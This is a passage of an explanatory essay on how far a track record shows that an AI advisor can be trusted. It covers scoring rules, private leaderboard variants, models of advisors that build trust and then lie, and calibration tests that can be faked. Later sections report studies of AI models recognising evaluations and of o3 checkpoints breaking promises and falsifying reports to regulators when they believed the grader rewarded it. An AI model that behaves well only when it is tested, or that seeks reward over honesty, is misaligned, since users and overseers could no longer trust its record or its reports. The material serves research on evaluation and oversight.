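| Ann | 0.04 | none answered | 0.04 |
| Ben | none answered | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Cal | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Cal's results suggest that the hard questions add 0.14 to anyone's error. Subtracting that from Ben's average error gives 0.02, which is lower than Ann's error, although Ben's raw average is four times hers.

This comparison depends on Cal, the only link between the other two, as older models were between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. The method also assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone. If Ann answers only medical questions because she is a doctor, the adjustment accounts for how easy medical questions are in general, but not for her medical training. Her adjusted score would then overstate how well she would do on legal questions.

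Scoring forecasters by their total can remove the incentive to skip questions, but only if each score is relative to a benchmark. Lower Brier scores are better, so a forecaster who never answers gets the best possible total, zero. If forecasters instead add up their leads over the crowd, they can expect to gain from answering any question on which they expect to beat it.

The drawback is that people can score points by copying. Sempere and Lawsen prove that when a score is relative to the other forecasters' average error, submitting the crowd's average forecast never scores worse than leaving the question blank. This follows from the identity behind equal weights. In the earlier example with forecasts of 80%, 60% and 30%, someone who copied the average would gain 0.04 without knowing anything about the question. One of the two, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that a newcomer could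 reach the site's top 100 within months by copying the community's median.

Total scores also reward answering more questions, which makes rankings hard to interpret. In summer 2025, a bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a contest that adds up points over many questions. That put it in the top 7%. But it also came 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so the other 500 all finished behind it. The same thing happened to bots in the next two Cups. One came 23rd of 539 overall and 23rd of the 42 who met that threshold, and the other came 33rd of 1,130 and 33rd of 54.

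Sempere and Lawsen suggest another fix: score each skipped question as if the forecaster had given the community's median, and then average over all questions. If the median is *m* and the true probability is *q*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*m* − *q*)² for skipping and *q*(1 − *q*) for answering *q*. Someone who knows the true probability therefore never loses by answering, and gains most when the median is furthest from it. The method gives little reward for answering first, since later forecasters can copy the answer. It also needs a crowd to supply the median. For private questions, users could enter their own first estimates in place of the median, and then see from the average how much the advisor had improved on them.

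Users can also set the questions themselves, which used to take a lot of work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates most of it. The system reads a news article or company report, proposes questions about what will happen next, and filters out vague or uncheckable ones. From 2,500 such texts, it produced 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. AI agents looked up the outcomes several months later. Based on a sample checked by an expert, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions were unusable and that the agents made errors on about 5%.

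Errors of that size make close comparisons harder. If 5% of outcomes are recorded incorrectly, advisors with true accuracies of 85% and 80% will appear to have accuracies of 81.5% and 77%, and telling them apart will take about 1,270 answers from each instead of 900. The filter also biases the sample, because it keeps only questions that will soon have clear answers.

### Twenty-seven private variants

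Companies can also choose which models' scores to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants there without having to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

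Publishing only the best of several scores makes a model look better than it is, because the best score is likely to be a lucky one. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The margin of error on each score was about 21 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would typically score about 20 points too high.

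In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that any company could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it published scores only for publicly available models. It calculated that luck adds about 11 points when a company tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, and that this bias shrinks as new votes come in. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. However, if the old votes still counted, 2,000 new ones would only reduce an 11-point bias to about seven points.

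The two sides were partly measuring different things. Singh and colleagues' simulation shows a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, though a summary in the same paper says 100 points from ten. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the leaderboard's side, objects that this gain combines the effect of choosing a lucky score with that of choosing a better model, which is what a leaderboard is for. The objection is sound. The variants' scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points for the best of 20 to be 50 points above the average. Luck alone has a standard deviation of about 11 points and, because variances add, explains only about a sixth of the variance. So roughly 42 of the 50 points would be real improvement and eight would be luck, which is close to LMArena's figure.

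"Real" here means better at winning votes on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on data from the site more than doubled its win rate on a related test but did little for its performance on other tasks. LMArena replied that this test uses an AI judge, not human votes.

The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first response missed the most interesting point. If companies can privately drop their worse scores, the public loses evidence about how good they are at building models. A company whose 27 variants all did well is more likely to build a good model next year than one that had a single success and 26 failures. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

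### Should users treat silence as bad news?

An argument from economics suggests that customers don't need such rules. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers may voluntarily reveal even unflattering facts. Suppose five vendors have tested their advisors and found accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. They can withhold their results but can't lie about them. If customers assumed that a silent vendor was average, at 70%, the vendors with 80% and 90% would publish. The silent ones would then average 60%, so the vendor with 70% would publish too. That would leave an average of 55%, so the vendor with 60% would also publish. Only the vendor with 50% would stay silent, and customers would infer that its advisor was the worst.

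The argument assumes customers know that the vendor has a result. Suppose instead that half of all vendors have never tested their advisors, and that customers can't tell which. If the vendors with 50% and 60% also stay silent, silent vendors will average about 66%. The vendor with 60% therefore gains by keeping quiet, and only those with 70% or more publish. The situation on Chatbot Arena was similar, because outsiders didn't know how many variants a company had tested. Registering every test before it starts would help, because customers could then see when a result was missing.

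Publishing results can also have drawbacks, such as revealing a client's confidential questions, so a good vendor may have an innocent reason not to publish. Customers also have to draw the right conclusion from a vendor's silence. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough of sellers who revealed nothing.

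When an advisor declines a single question, the user can at least see that an answer is missing. The advisor may have declined because the question lacks essential facts or because a safety rule forbids an answer, so declining is not always an error. The harshest scoring counts every declined question as an error, which gives the advisor with 54 right answers a score of 54%. Users who score this way also give developers a reason to build models that guess.

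## Can an untrustworthy advisor build a good record?

An advisor may answer every question correctly and still be waiting for a chance to mislead its user. How far a good record should ease that suspicion depends on the likelihood ratio: the probability of such a record from a hostile advisor, divided by its probability from an honest one. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of hostility = old odds × likelihood ratio.

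Suppose a user starts with a 10% suspicion that an advisor is hostile, or odds of 1 to 9, and asks it 1,000 small questions. If a hostile advisor would answer small questions exactly as an honest one does, the likelihood ratio is 1, and 1,000 correct answers leave the suspicion at 10%. The answers are good evidence that the advisor is competent, but a hostile advisor can also be competent.

The user learns more from the record if a hostile advisor sometimes slips. If an honest advisor is always right on these questions and a hostile one is wrong 1% of the time, each correct answer multiplies the odds that the advisor is hostile by 0.99. A 10% suspicion then falls to 3.9% after 100 correct answers and to about one in 200,000 after 1,000.

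Ordinary mistakes make slips much harder to see. Suppose both kinds of advisor make honest mistakes on 5% of questions, and the hostile one also gives a wrong answer to 1% of the questions it could have got right. Its total error rate is 5.95%. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, which is what an honest advisor would average, the likelihood ratio is

(0.9405/0.95)⁹⁵⁰ × (0.0595/0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.43,

and the suspicion falls only to 4.5%. Getting it down to 1% takes about 2,800 answers, compared with 240 if honest advisors never make mistakes.

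These figures assume that the hostile advisor slips at random. If it would mislead the user only on questions with a million dollars at stake, and the record contains none, the ratio is 1 again.

### Telling the truth until a lie pays

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) works out when a hostile advisor would hold back like this. In its model, a user repeatedly gets advice from someone who may be a friend or an enemy, and can judge which only from the advisor's past behaviour. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy gains when the user makes a wrong decision, but also gains from being believed later, so it may tell the truth for a while.

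Two decisions are enough to show the condition. Suppose the enemy gains the amount at stake (*s*₁ in the first decision, *s*₂ in the second) if the user acts on a lie, and nothing if the user acts on true advice. The user discovers any lie before the next decision and ignores the advisor from then on. After the first decision, the user returns with a second with probability *δ*.

At the second decision the enemy has no reputation left to protect, so it lies and gains *s*₂. At the first, a lie earns *s*₁ and ends the relationship, while the truth earns nothing now and *δs*₂ on average later. The enemy therefore tells the truth at first if

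*δs*₂ > *s*₁.

Suppose the stakes are $1,000 and then $100,000, with *δ* = 0.9. The enemy tells the truth first because the later stake is worth $90,000 to it now, compared with $1,000 for the first. That truthful answer therefore leaves a user's initial 10% suspicion unchanged. Following the advice on the $100,000 decision may still be reasonable, because it is right with 90% probability.

Suppose the user now caps every decision at $1,000. Waiting is worth only $900 to the enemy, so it lies at once. The user loses $1,000 and learns that the advisor is an enemy. In this model, a true first answer proves that the advisor is a friend.

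But the user can't later remove the cap, because an enemy that expected this would have waited for it. Stakes can rise safely only if each stake is less than 1/*δ* times the previous one. With *δ* = 0.9, that allows increases of about 11%, so going from $1,000 to $1 million takes 66 steps. With *δ* = 0.99, it takes 688 steps, because an enemy that is more certain of being consulted again has more reason to wait.

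A cap on each decision also fails if outcomes arrive late. An enemy can lie about ten $1,000 decisions before the user learns the result of the first. The same problem arises across the customers of an AI product. If 100,000 people each risk $1,000 on its advice on the same day, $100 million is at stake, even though each person has kept to the cap.

According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the advisor in such models usually builds trust and then exploits it, which destroys the trust. The trust is destroyed only if the user recognises the lie. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisors whose information is unreliable, such as financial gurus, and found that these advisors can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully exposed.

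Suppose a guru's honest tips are right 70% of the time. A deliberately reversed tip is then wrong 70% of the time, compared with 30% for an honest one. If a user thinks there is a 10% chance that the guru is an enemy, a wrong tip raises that to only 21%, even if the user knows that an enemy would have lied on that occasion. Most users would go on listening, and the guru can win back the lost trust with a few honest tips.

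### Honest advisors who protect their reputation

Advisors with no hostile motive can also distort their answers. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, studied experts who care only about seeming well informed. In their simplest example, an expert who doesn't know their own ability receives a private signal about a yes-or-no event and makes a report, which an evaluator later compares with the outcome. If signals are right 80% of the time on average, the expert reports honestly only when the event's prior probability is between 20% and 80%.

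Suppose a credit analyst gets such signals about a company with a 10% prior chance of default. A signal of trouble raises the chance to 31%, and a reassuring signal lowers it to 3%. Default is unlikely in both cases, so an analyst who wants to look competent always says "no default". The analyst is then right 90% of the time, but the client never learns which signal the analyst saw.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when experts' signals vary continuously, complete honesty is impossible except in special cases, even if experts can word their reports however they like. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what everyone already expects, because an extreme prediction looks like it came from a bad signal. Experts who know their own ability may instead exaggerate if the evaluator takes the report to be their full considered belief. In the model, competition doesn't make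 experts more honest if their signals are independent and rewards are not winner-take-all.

A client can remove the incentive to distort forecasts by fixing the reward in advance. If pay depends linearly on the Brier score, an analyst who believes the probability is 31% does best by saying 31%. The distortion comes from the analyst trying to impress a client who judges talent.

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an advisor who wants exactly what the client wants but may lie anyway. In one example, a financial advisor recommends an asset to a client who suspects her of trying to offload surplus stock. Recommending it always lowers her reputation, even if the asset does well, because a biased advisor recommends it more often. If she expects to give valuable advice later, she may therefore protect her reputation by saying "don't buy" when she believes the client should buy.

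An unbiased advisor in Morris's model protects her reputation because clients give her advice more weight when they trust her. If the asset does well half the time and her signal is right 80% of the time, a client who is 90% sure that she is unbiased responds to "buy" in the final period by putting the chance of success at 75%, while a client who is only 50% sure puts it at 60%. If later decisions matter enough to her, her first answer carries no information. Concern for reputation also restrains biased advisors and helps clients identify them, and Morris finds that the net effect can be positive or negative.

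### Passing a calibration test without any knowledge

Even an advisor who knows nothing can pass a calibration test, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that the advisor can do this by choosing forecasts partly at random.

A fixed rule wouldn't be enough. If it rained exactly on the days when the rule gave less than 50%, all the low forecasts would be too low and all the high ones too high. Randomising works because the weather can't depend on a random choice the forecaster hasn't made yet.

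Foster published a simpler version in 1999 that needs only a tally of past forecasts and outcomes. The forecaster says only 5%, 15%, 25% and so on, and each number stands for a ten-point range. Suppose it has rained 46 times after 100 forecasts of 35%, which is six above the top of the 30% to 40% range. It has rained 38 times after 100 forecasts of 45%, which is two below the bottom of the 40% to 50% range. Today she chooses between the two at random, saying 35% with probability 2/(6 + 2), or 25%, and 45% with probability 75%.

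If it rains, the excess of six grows by 0.6 in the first case, and the shortfall of two shrinks by 0.6 in the second. With these odds, the two effects on the sum of squared mismatches cancel on average, apart from a small remainder, and the same is true if it stays dry. When the past frequency for some forecast is already within its range, she uses that forecast. The expected sum therefore grows by less than 1 a day, whatever the weather. After 10,000 days it is below 10,000, so even without any knowledge of meteorology, she typically keeps the mismatch for any one forecast below 100 days, or 1% of the total.

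In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni showed that stricter tests have the same weakness. His result covers any test that ends after a fixed number of days and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. The proof treats forecasting as a game in which an opponent picks the probabilities to make the forecaster fail. A forecaster who knew the opponent's choice could announce those probabilities and pass 95% of the time. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games with one winner and one loser, then implies that a single randomised strategy passes at least 95% of the time against every choice the opponent could make.

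Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this in 2008 to tests with no fixed end. Their result covers tests in which a decision to fail the forecaster on a given date depends only on the theory's predictions and the outcomes up to that date, not on its predictions for later dates.

These theorems cover only tests that a true expert would pass in every possible world, so they don't show that an ignorant advisor could build every kind of good record. They don't cover a requirement to get 90% of yes-or-no questions right, for example, because even a perfect expert on coin tosses would fail it. Someone answering 50 such questions by tossing a coin has about two chances in a billion of getting 45 or more right.

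Skill scores offer similar protection. If the chance of rain is 20% every day, Foster's forecaster ends up saying roughly 20% and does no better than the base rate. If some days are more predictable than others, a forecaster with knowledge can do better. But a true expert will also fail a test of skill on a subject that nobody can predict, so a user who sees no skill can't tell whether the advisor is ignorant or the subject is unpredictable.

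### Tests that are harder to fake

Comparing rivals is another way out, as Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008. Let *P* be the probability that a true expert's forecasts gave to the whole sequence of outcomes that occurred, and *Q* the probability that an ignorant rival's forecasts gave to it. The expert's forecasts are correct, so the average of *Q*/*P* over all possible sequences is at most

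Σ *P* × (*Q*/*P*) = Σ *Q* = 1.

A positive quantity that averages at most 1 can reach 20 no more than one time in 20. The ignorant rival therefore has at most a 5% chance of beating the expert by a factor of 20, however it randomises. The comparison works only if one of the two is an expert, because it will still rank one advisor above the other when both are ignorant.

A prize for the top forecaster still encourages exaggeration, but Frongillo and colleagues also analysed a lottery that removes this incentive completely. The organisers award one point for each event by random draw, with better odds for better forecasts, and the forecaster with the most points wins. However, the guarantee of picking a near-best forecaster from 100 needs about 444,000 events, with the same tolerance of 0.1 and 5% risk as before.

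Limits on computation help against some ignorant forecasters. In 2009 Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a test that runs quickly, but an ignorant forecaster could reliably pass it only by solving problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. Ordinary calibration tests don't offer this protection, because an ignorant forecaster can pass them using Foster's method, which takes a few sums a day.

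In 2018, Rahul Deb, Mallesh Pai and Maher Said studied an employer who wants to hire only good forecasters. An applicant receives new information as an election approaches and may misreport it to seem more skilled. Under the best contract that doesn't use chance, the employer judges a single prediction made at a well-chosen time and ignores the applicant's other forecasts, because a weak applicant could shape those to resemble a strong one's. Timing matters because hardly anyone has useful information very early, and by the eve of the election weak forecasters may have caught up.

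### Language models that recognise tests

To behave well only on small or graded questions, a language model would have to be able to tell them from the others. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often recognise when someone is evaluating them, but how often is hard to measure. Researchers compare test transcripts with transcripts of ordinary use, and Li and colleagues found that the choice of model to generate the ordinary transcripts accounted for 11% of the variance in results and could change the models' ranking. Questions that measured one model's awareness well could do no better than chance on another.

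*Evaluation awareness* can also mean something superficial. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that in small models the signal was concentrated in a few words of the prompt, while models approaching 12 billion parameters showed more reasoning about the situation and more memorisation of benchmarks.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In every model the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. But the two sets of prompts may differ in other ways that the probe picks up. A model can also represent the difference without acting on it.

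The best evidence about behaviour comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers tested whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. Behaviour can't show which one the model is following when the two coincide, so they trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, that set the two apart. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

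Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by breaking that promise. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the results for two checkpoints (saved stages of training) of OpenAI's o3.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
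|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With about 300 runs per condition, luck can't explain the difference between the gaps. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern. So did harmless choices of programming style. Over four checkpoints, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, but their choices changed much less when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and EU law.

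The method also passed a check on models whose tendencies Højmark and colleagues already partly knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b in a way that taught it to cheat on programming tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the one that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, which had learned cheating less thoroughly, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

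### From broken promises to bad advice

The o3 checkpoints show that training can produce a model whose honesty depends heavily on what it believes will earn a good mark. If such a model gave advice, its record on graded questions would be a poor guide to its advice on questions it thought would go ungraded or be graded by a different standard.

But these were unfinished models from a single training run without safety training, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The results don't establish that the released o3, or any other product, gives worse advice when nobody is checking. A direct test would have to compare a model's accuracy on questions it takes for a test with its accuracy on equally hard questions it takes for real ones.

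A model that seeks reward also differs from Sobel's enemy because it gains nothing from the user's losses. If its grades depend on outcomes, it has reason to be right. The danger is greater when graders judge advice before the outcome is known, since they may reward an answer for looking right. However, Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek good grades as a means to some other goal, and their measurements can't distinguish that from seeking grades for their own sake.

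For everyday advice, users can avoid the problem of separate tests by grading the advisor's answers to a random sample of their real questions once the outcomes are known. With random sampling, the analyst would not have known which reports the employer would check. Sampling does little for very rare, high-stakes questions, because a random sample will hardly ever include one.

### Copies, reruns and inspection

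An employer can't find out how an analyst would have behaved with different beliefs about the boss. Højmark and colleagues could come close to doing this with an AI model because it can be copied. Testers can also put a copy in a staged high-stakes case, see what it does, and start again with another copy that remembers nothing. In Sobel's model, the enemy's good record consists of small questions, so staged cases supply the missing evidence about how an advisor behaves when the stakes are high.

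The value of staged cases depends on how often a hostile model would recognise them as tests. We again start with a 10% suspicion that the model is hostile, and assume that an honest model would pass every staged case. If a hostile model recognises each case as a test 70% of the time and fails the case otherwise, ten passes lower the suspicion to 0.3%. If it recognises 99% of them, ten passes lower it only to 9.1%. Both figures treat the cases as independent, but a model that recognises one may well recognise others built the same way. Measurements of evaluation awareness therefore matter for track records, even when they involve no bad behaviour.

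Inspecting a model's internal activity can provide evidence that its answers don't. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic on training Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled episodes, a monitor found internal signs that the model was taking a grader into account, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. The monitor detects awareness of a grader, which may be harmless.

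Implanting beliefs has limits too. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably. If it found nothing in a new model, the model might not seek reward, or it might not have adopted the implanted beliefs. They also doubt whether the method will keep working on more capable models, which might detect that their beliefs were altered.

Inspection has succeeded in at least one controlled trial. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal this. Samuel Marks and colleagues reported that three of the teams uncovered the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only send it questions and read the answers, which is all that most customers of a commercial AI advisor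 can do.

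## How do people respond to an AI advisor's record?

Even a complete and honest record helps only if people give it the right weight. Researchers test this by giving people a task, showing them an algorithm's answer, and measuring how often or how far they move towards it. The advisors in experiments from before 2025 were mostly simple statistical models, far weaker than today's AI systems, but the people taking the advice have probably changed less.

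### A stated accuracy and twenty answers

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) recruited 1,994 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker read descriptions of 40 real speed dates. For each date, they predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. The researchers told four groups that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large earlier data set, and told a fifth group nothing about its accuracy. All five groups saw the same model predictions.

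The researchers measured how often workers who disagreed with the model switched to its answer. In the first 20 rounds, the stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching. Every worker then learned how many of those rounds they had got right and how many the model had, which was always 16 (80%). In the last 20 rounds, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

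After the feedback, workers in every group agreed with the model more often, even those who had expected 90% or 95% accuracy and saw 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 workers had matched the model's accuracy, so nearly all had just learned that it was more accurate than they were. They seem to have compared the model's accuracy with their own rather than with the advertised figure, which is the right comparison for someone choosing between the model's answer and their own.

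In a second experiment, with 757 workers, the model got either 11 or all 20 of the first 20 cases right. Its stated accuracy, 60% or 90%, still affected how much workers relied on it after it got all 20 right, but had no detectable effect after it got only 11 right. In a third experiment, with 1,042 workers, observed accuracy again affected reliance whatever the stated accuracy was. A wider gap in stated accuracy, 50% against 90%, still affected reliance after a poor start.

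These reactions were only partly justified. The stated figures came from tests on 500 people, so if the new cases were of the same kind, 20 of them should barely change anyone's estimate. For example, 450 right out of 500 plus 16 out of 20 is still about 90%. But a model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 only about once in 17,000 tries, so workers who saw that had good reason to disregard the 90% figure. A model that is right 60% of the time would get all 20 right only about once in 27,000 tries. Workers who saw a perfect start therefore had good reason to disregard the 60% figure too, but they still gave it some weight.

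Later studies also found that stated figures have little effect on what people do. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), a model's stated accuracy explained 3.5% of the variation in how much people said they trusted it, but only 0.8% of the variation in how often they switched to its prediction. The model's stated confidence in each prediction explained 11% of the variation in how accurate people believed the model was, but had no significant effect on how often they switched.

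He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) wondered whether people don't understand accuracy figures, so they used analogies to explain an AI's accuracy in two experiments on loan decisions, with 281 and 248 participants. The analogies did not make participants better at relying on the AI when it was right and rejecting its advice when it was wrong. The researchers suspected that participants overestimated their own ability at the task. If so, even people who understood the AI's accuracy would compare it with too high an estimate of their own.

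### Watching an algorithm err

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described what they called algorithm aversion. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example of how well MBA students would do. People who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster.

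One mistake is rarely strong evidence. By Laplace's rule, an advisor with 45 right answers out of 50 has an estimated accuracy of 88%, and one more wrong answer lowers that to 87%. Someone who abandons the advisor at that point must already have been close to doing so, or must think the mistake revealed something beyond the error rate.

In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. In one of their experiments, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people.

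The two results conflict less than their names suggest, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model make mistakes also chose it. Yin and colleagues note that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's prediction and their own. The task also matters. In another study, people distrusted an automated system that predicted which jokes they would find funny, even though it outperformed human recommenders. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

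This doesn't fully explain why the speed-dating workers relied on the model more after learning that it had made four mistakes in 20. The reason may be that they saw the model's total next to their own worse total, rather than a series of individual mistakes. Anyone presenting an advisor's record to users could easily do the same, though none of these experiments compared the two forms of feedback.

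### Judging the advisor by agreement

People often get no feedback on an advisor's accuracy, because outcomes arrive late or never. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied what people use instead. They picked 20 cases, again from speed dating, on which at least 80% of people in a pilot study had confidently given the same answer. Some of those popular answers were wrong. Three groups of workers then each saw a model that gave the popular answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases, without being told how accurate it was.

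Workers followed a model more on the next ten cases if it had agreed with them more in the past. In a second experiment, workers learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. They then relied mostly on that figure, and past agreement no longer affected how much they followed the model.

Agreement is a poor substitute for a record. If a person is right with probability *p* and an advisor with probability *a*, and their errors on yes-or-no questions are independent, they will agree with probability

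*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*a*.

Someone who is right 62% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate advisor on 60% of questions and with a 60% accurate advisor on 52%. Telling those two advisors apart by agreement takes about 740 questions each, by the standard test used earlier for 85% and 80%, compared with about 30 each if the answers are marked. If the person is right 50% of the time, agreement carries no information about an advisor's accuracy.

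If an advisor's errors are not independent of the user's, agreement can be a misleading sign of accuracy. An advisor that shares all of a user's mistakes will agree every time, and so will a chatbot that flatters. An advisor that is right exactly where the user is wrong would be the most useful, but judging advisors by agreement leads people to discount it.

A third experiment showed that people also take their own confidence into account. Disagreeing with the model on cases where they felt sure made workers rely on it less if they had mostly agreed with it on other cases where they felt sure. If they had mostly agreed with it on cases where they felt unsure, the disagreement did not affect their reliance.

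### Unfamiliar cases

A record can become a poor guide when the cases change, so it matters whether users notice. In Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, 1,296 online workers took part in each of three tasks. In two, workers used real US criminal records to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, or reoffend within two years. The researchers trained the AI only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, then tested it on younger ones as well. In the third task, workers guessed a person's profession from a biography. The researchers trained the AI on longer biographies and added shorter ones to the test. Each worker judged ten cases like those the AI was trained on and ten unlike them.

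| Task | AI alone, familiar cases | AI alone, unfamiliar cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

The AI's 7.5-point lead on release terms disappeared with younger defendants, so people should have relied on it much less in those cases. Agreement with the AI was about 10 points lower on unfamiliar cases in both criminal-justice tasks, but no lower in the profession task.

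The evidence that people noticed the shift in the first two tasks is weak. Answers from a group that never saw the AI's predictions also matched those predictions less often for younger defendants, so at least part of the drop reflects how people judge young defendants rather than suspicion of the AI. On reoffending, two of the three groups that could see the AI's predictions while judging showed no significant drop.

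Liu and colleagues also let some workers change a defendant's details and see how that affected the prediction. In the criminal-justice tasks, workers found this more useful than a fixed explanation, but it didn't make their decisions more accurate.

Chiang and Yin (2021) found in *You’d Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* that participants relied on a model more when the data differed from its training data. Telling people that a model may do worse on unfamiliar data reduced this over-reliance. Showing them charts of the data and of the model's performance did not seem to help. A plain warning is therefore worth giving, but someone has to know that the cases have changed.

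### Weights measured in 2026

In Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 Americans looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way the AI reaches its answers.) They then saw an AI's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimates. The AI was right 76.3% of the time. A participant's estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. By that measure, participants were right 61.8% of the time before seeing the AI's prediction and 66.2% after. If they had adopted the AI's answer every time, their accuracy would have risen by 14.5 percentage points instead of 4.4.

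Participants left 78.6% of their estimates unchanged. Much of that was reasonable, because they mostly kept their estimates when the AI agreed with them, and agreement adds little for someone who is already 95% sure. Their other responses are harder to justify. The AI said "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were not. If the participant's evidence and the AI's are independent, then under Bayes' rule an answer of "over 21" should multiply the participant's odds that the person is over 21 by 82.5/30, or 2.75. The table compares that with what participants did after hearing "over 21".

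| First estimate that the person is over 21 | Average change, in points | Change under Bayes' rule, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | +29 | at most +13 |
| 40% to 50% | +8 | +23 to +25 |
| 90% or more | about 1 either way | at most +6 |

People who were unsure shifted their estimates toward the AI's answer about a third as far as Bayes' rule recommends, while people who were nearly certain of the opposite answer shifted more than twice as far as the rule recommends. The AI saw the same photograph as the participants, so its answer was not fully independent evidence. This could justify the small shifts, but it makes the large ones harder to justify. The large shifts may still have been sensible, because participants often gave probabilities close to 0% or 100% despite being right only 62% of the time, and many of those estimates were probably overconfident.

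A simple rule matches people's average responses more closely than a modified version of Bayes' rule. Under the simple rule, people already on the AI's side of 50% keep their estimate, and the others move 56% of the way from their estimate to 50%. People therefore treated the AI's answer more as a reason to stop disagreeing than as evidence with a particular strength. Individuals varied a good deal, and 32 of the 377 never changed an estimate.

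Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how often the AI was right overall (76%), about people over 21, and about people under 21. This information made no significant difference to the accuracy of their final estimates. It also had almost no effect on how often they later believed the AI had been right, which averaged 68% in this half and 67% in the other.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants played city managers as part of a university course and forecast things like the number of applications for a grant. The researchers wrote the advice and labelled it as coming from the city's "enterprise AI", a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When both AIs gave advice, the weights that best fitted the final forecasts were 0.35 on the participant's own first forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI.

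With only one advisor, the ranking depended on how the researchers measured it.

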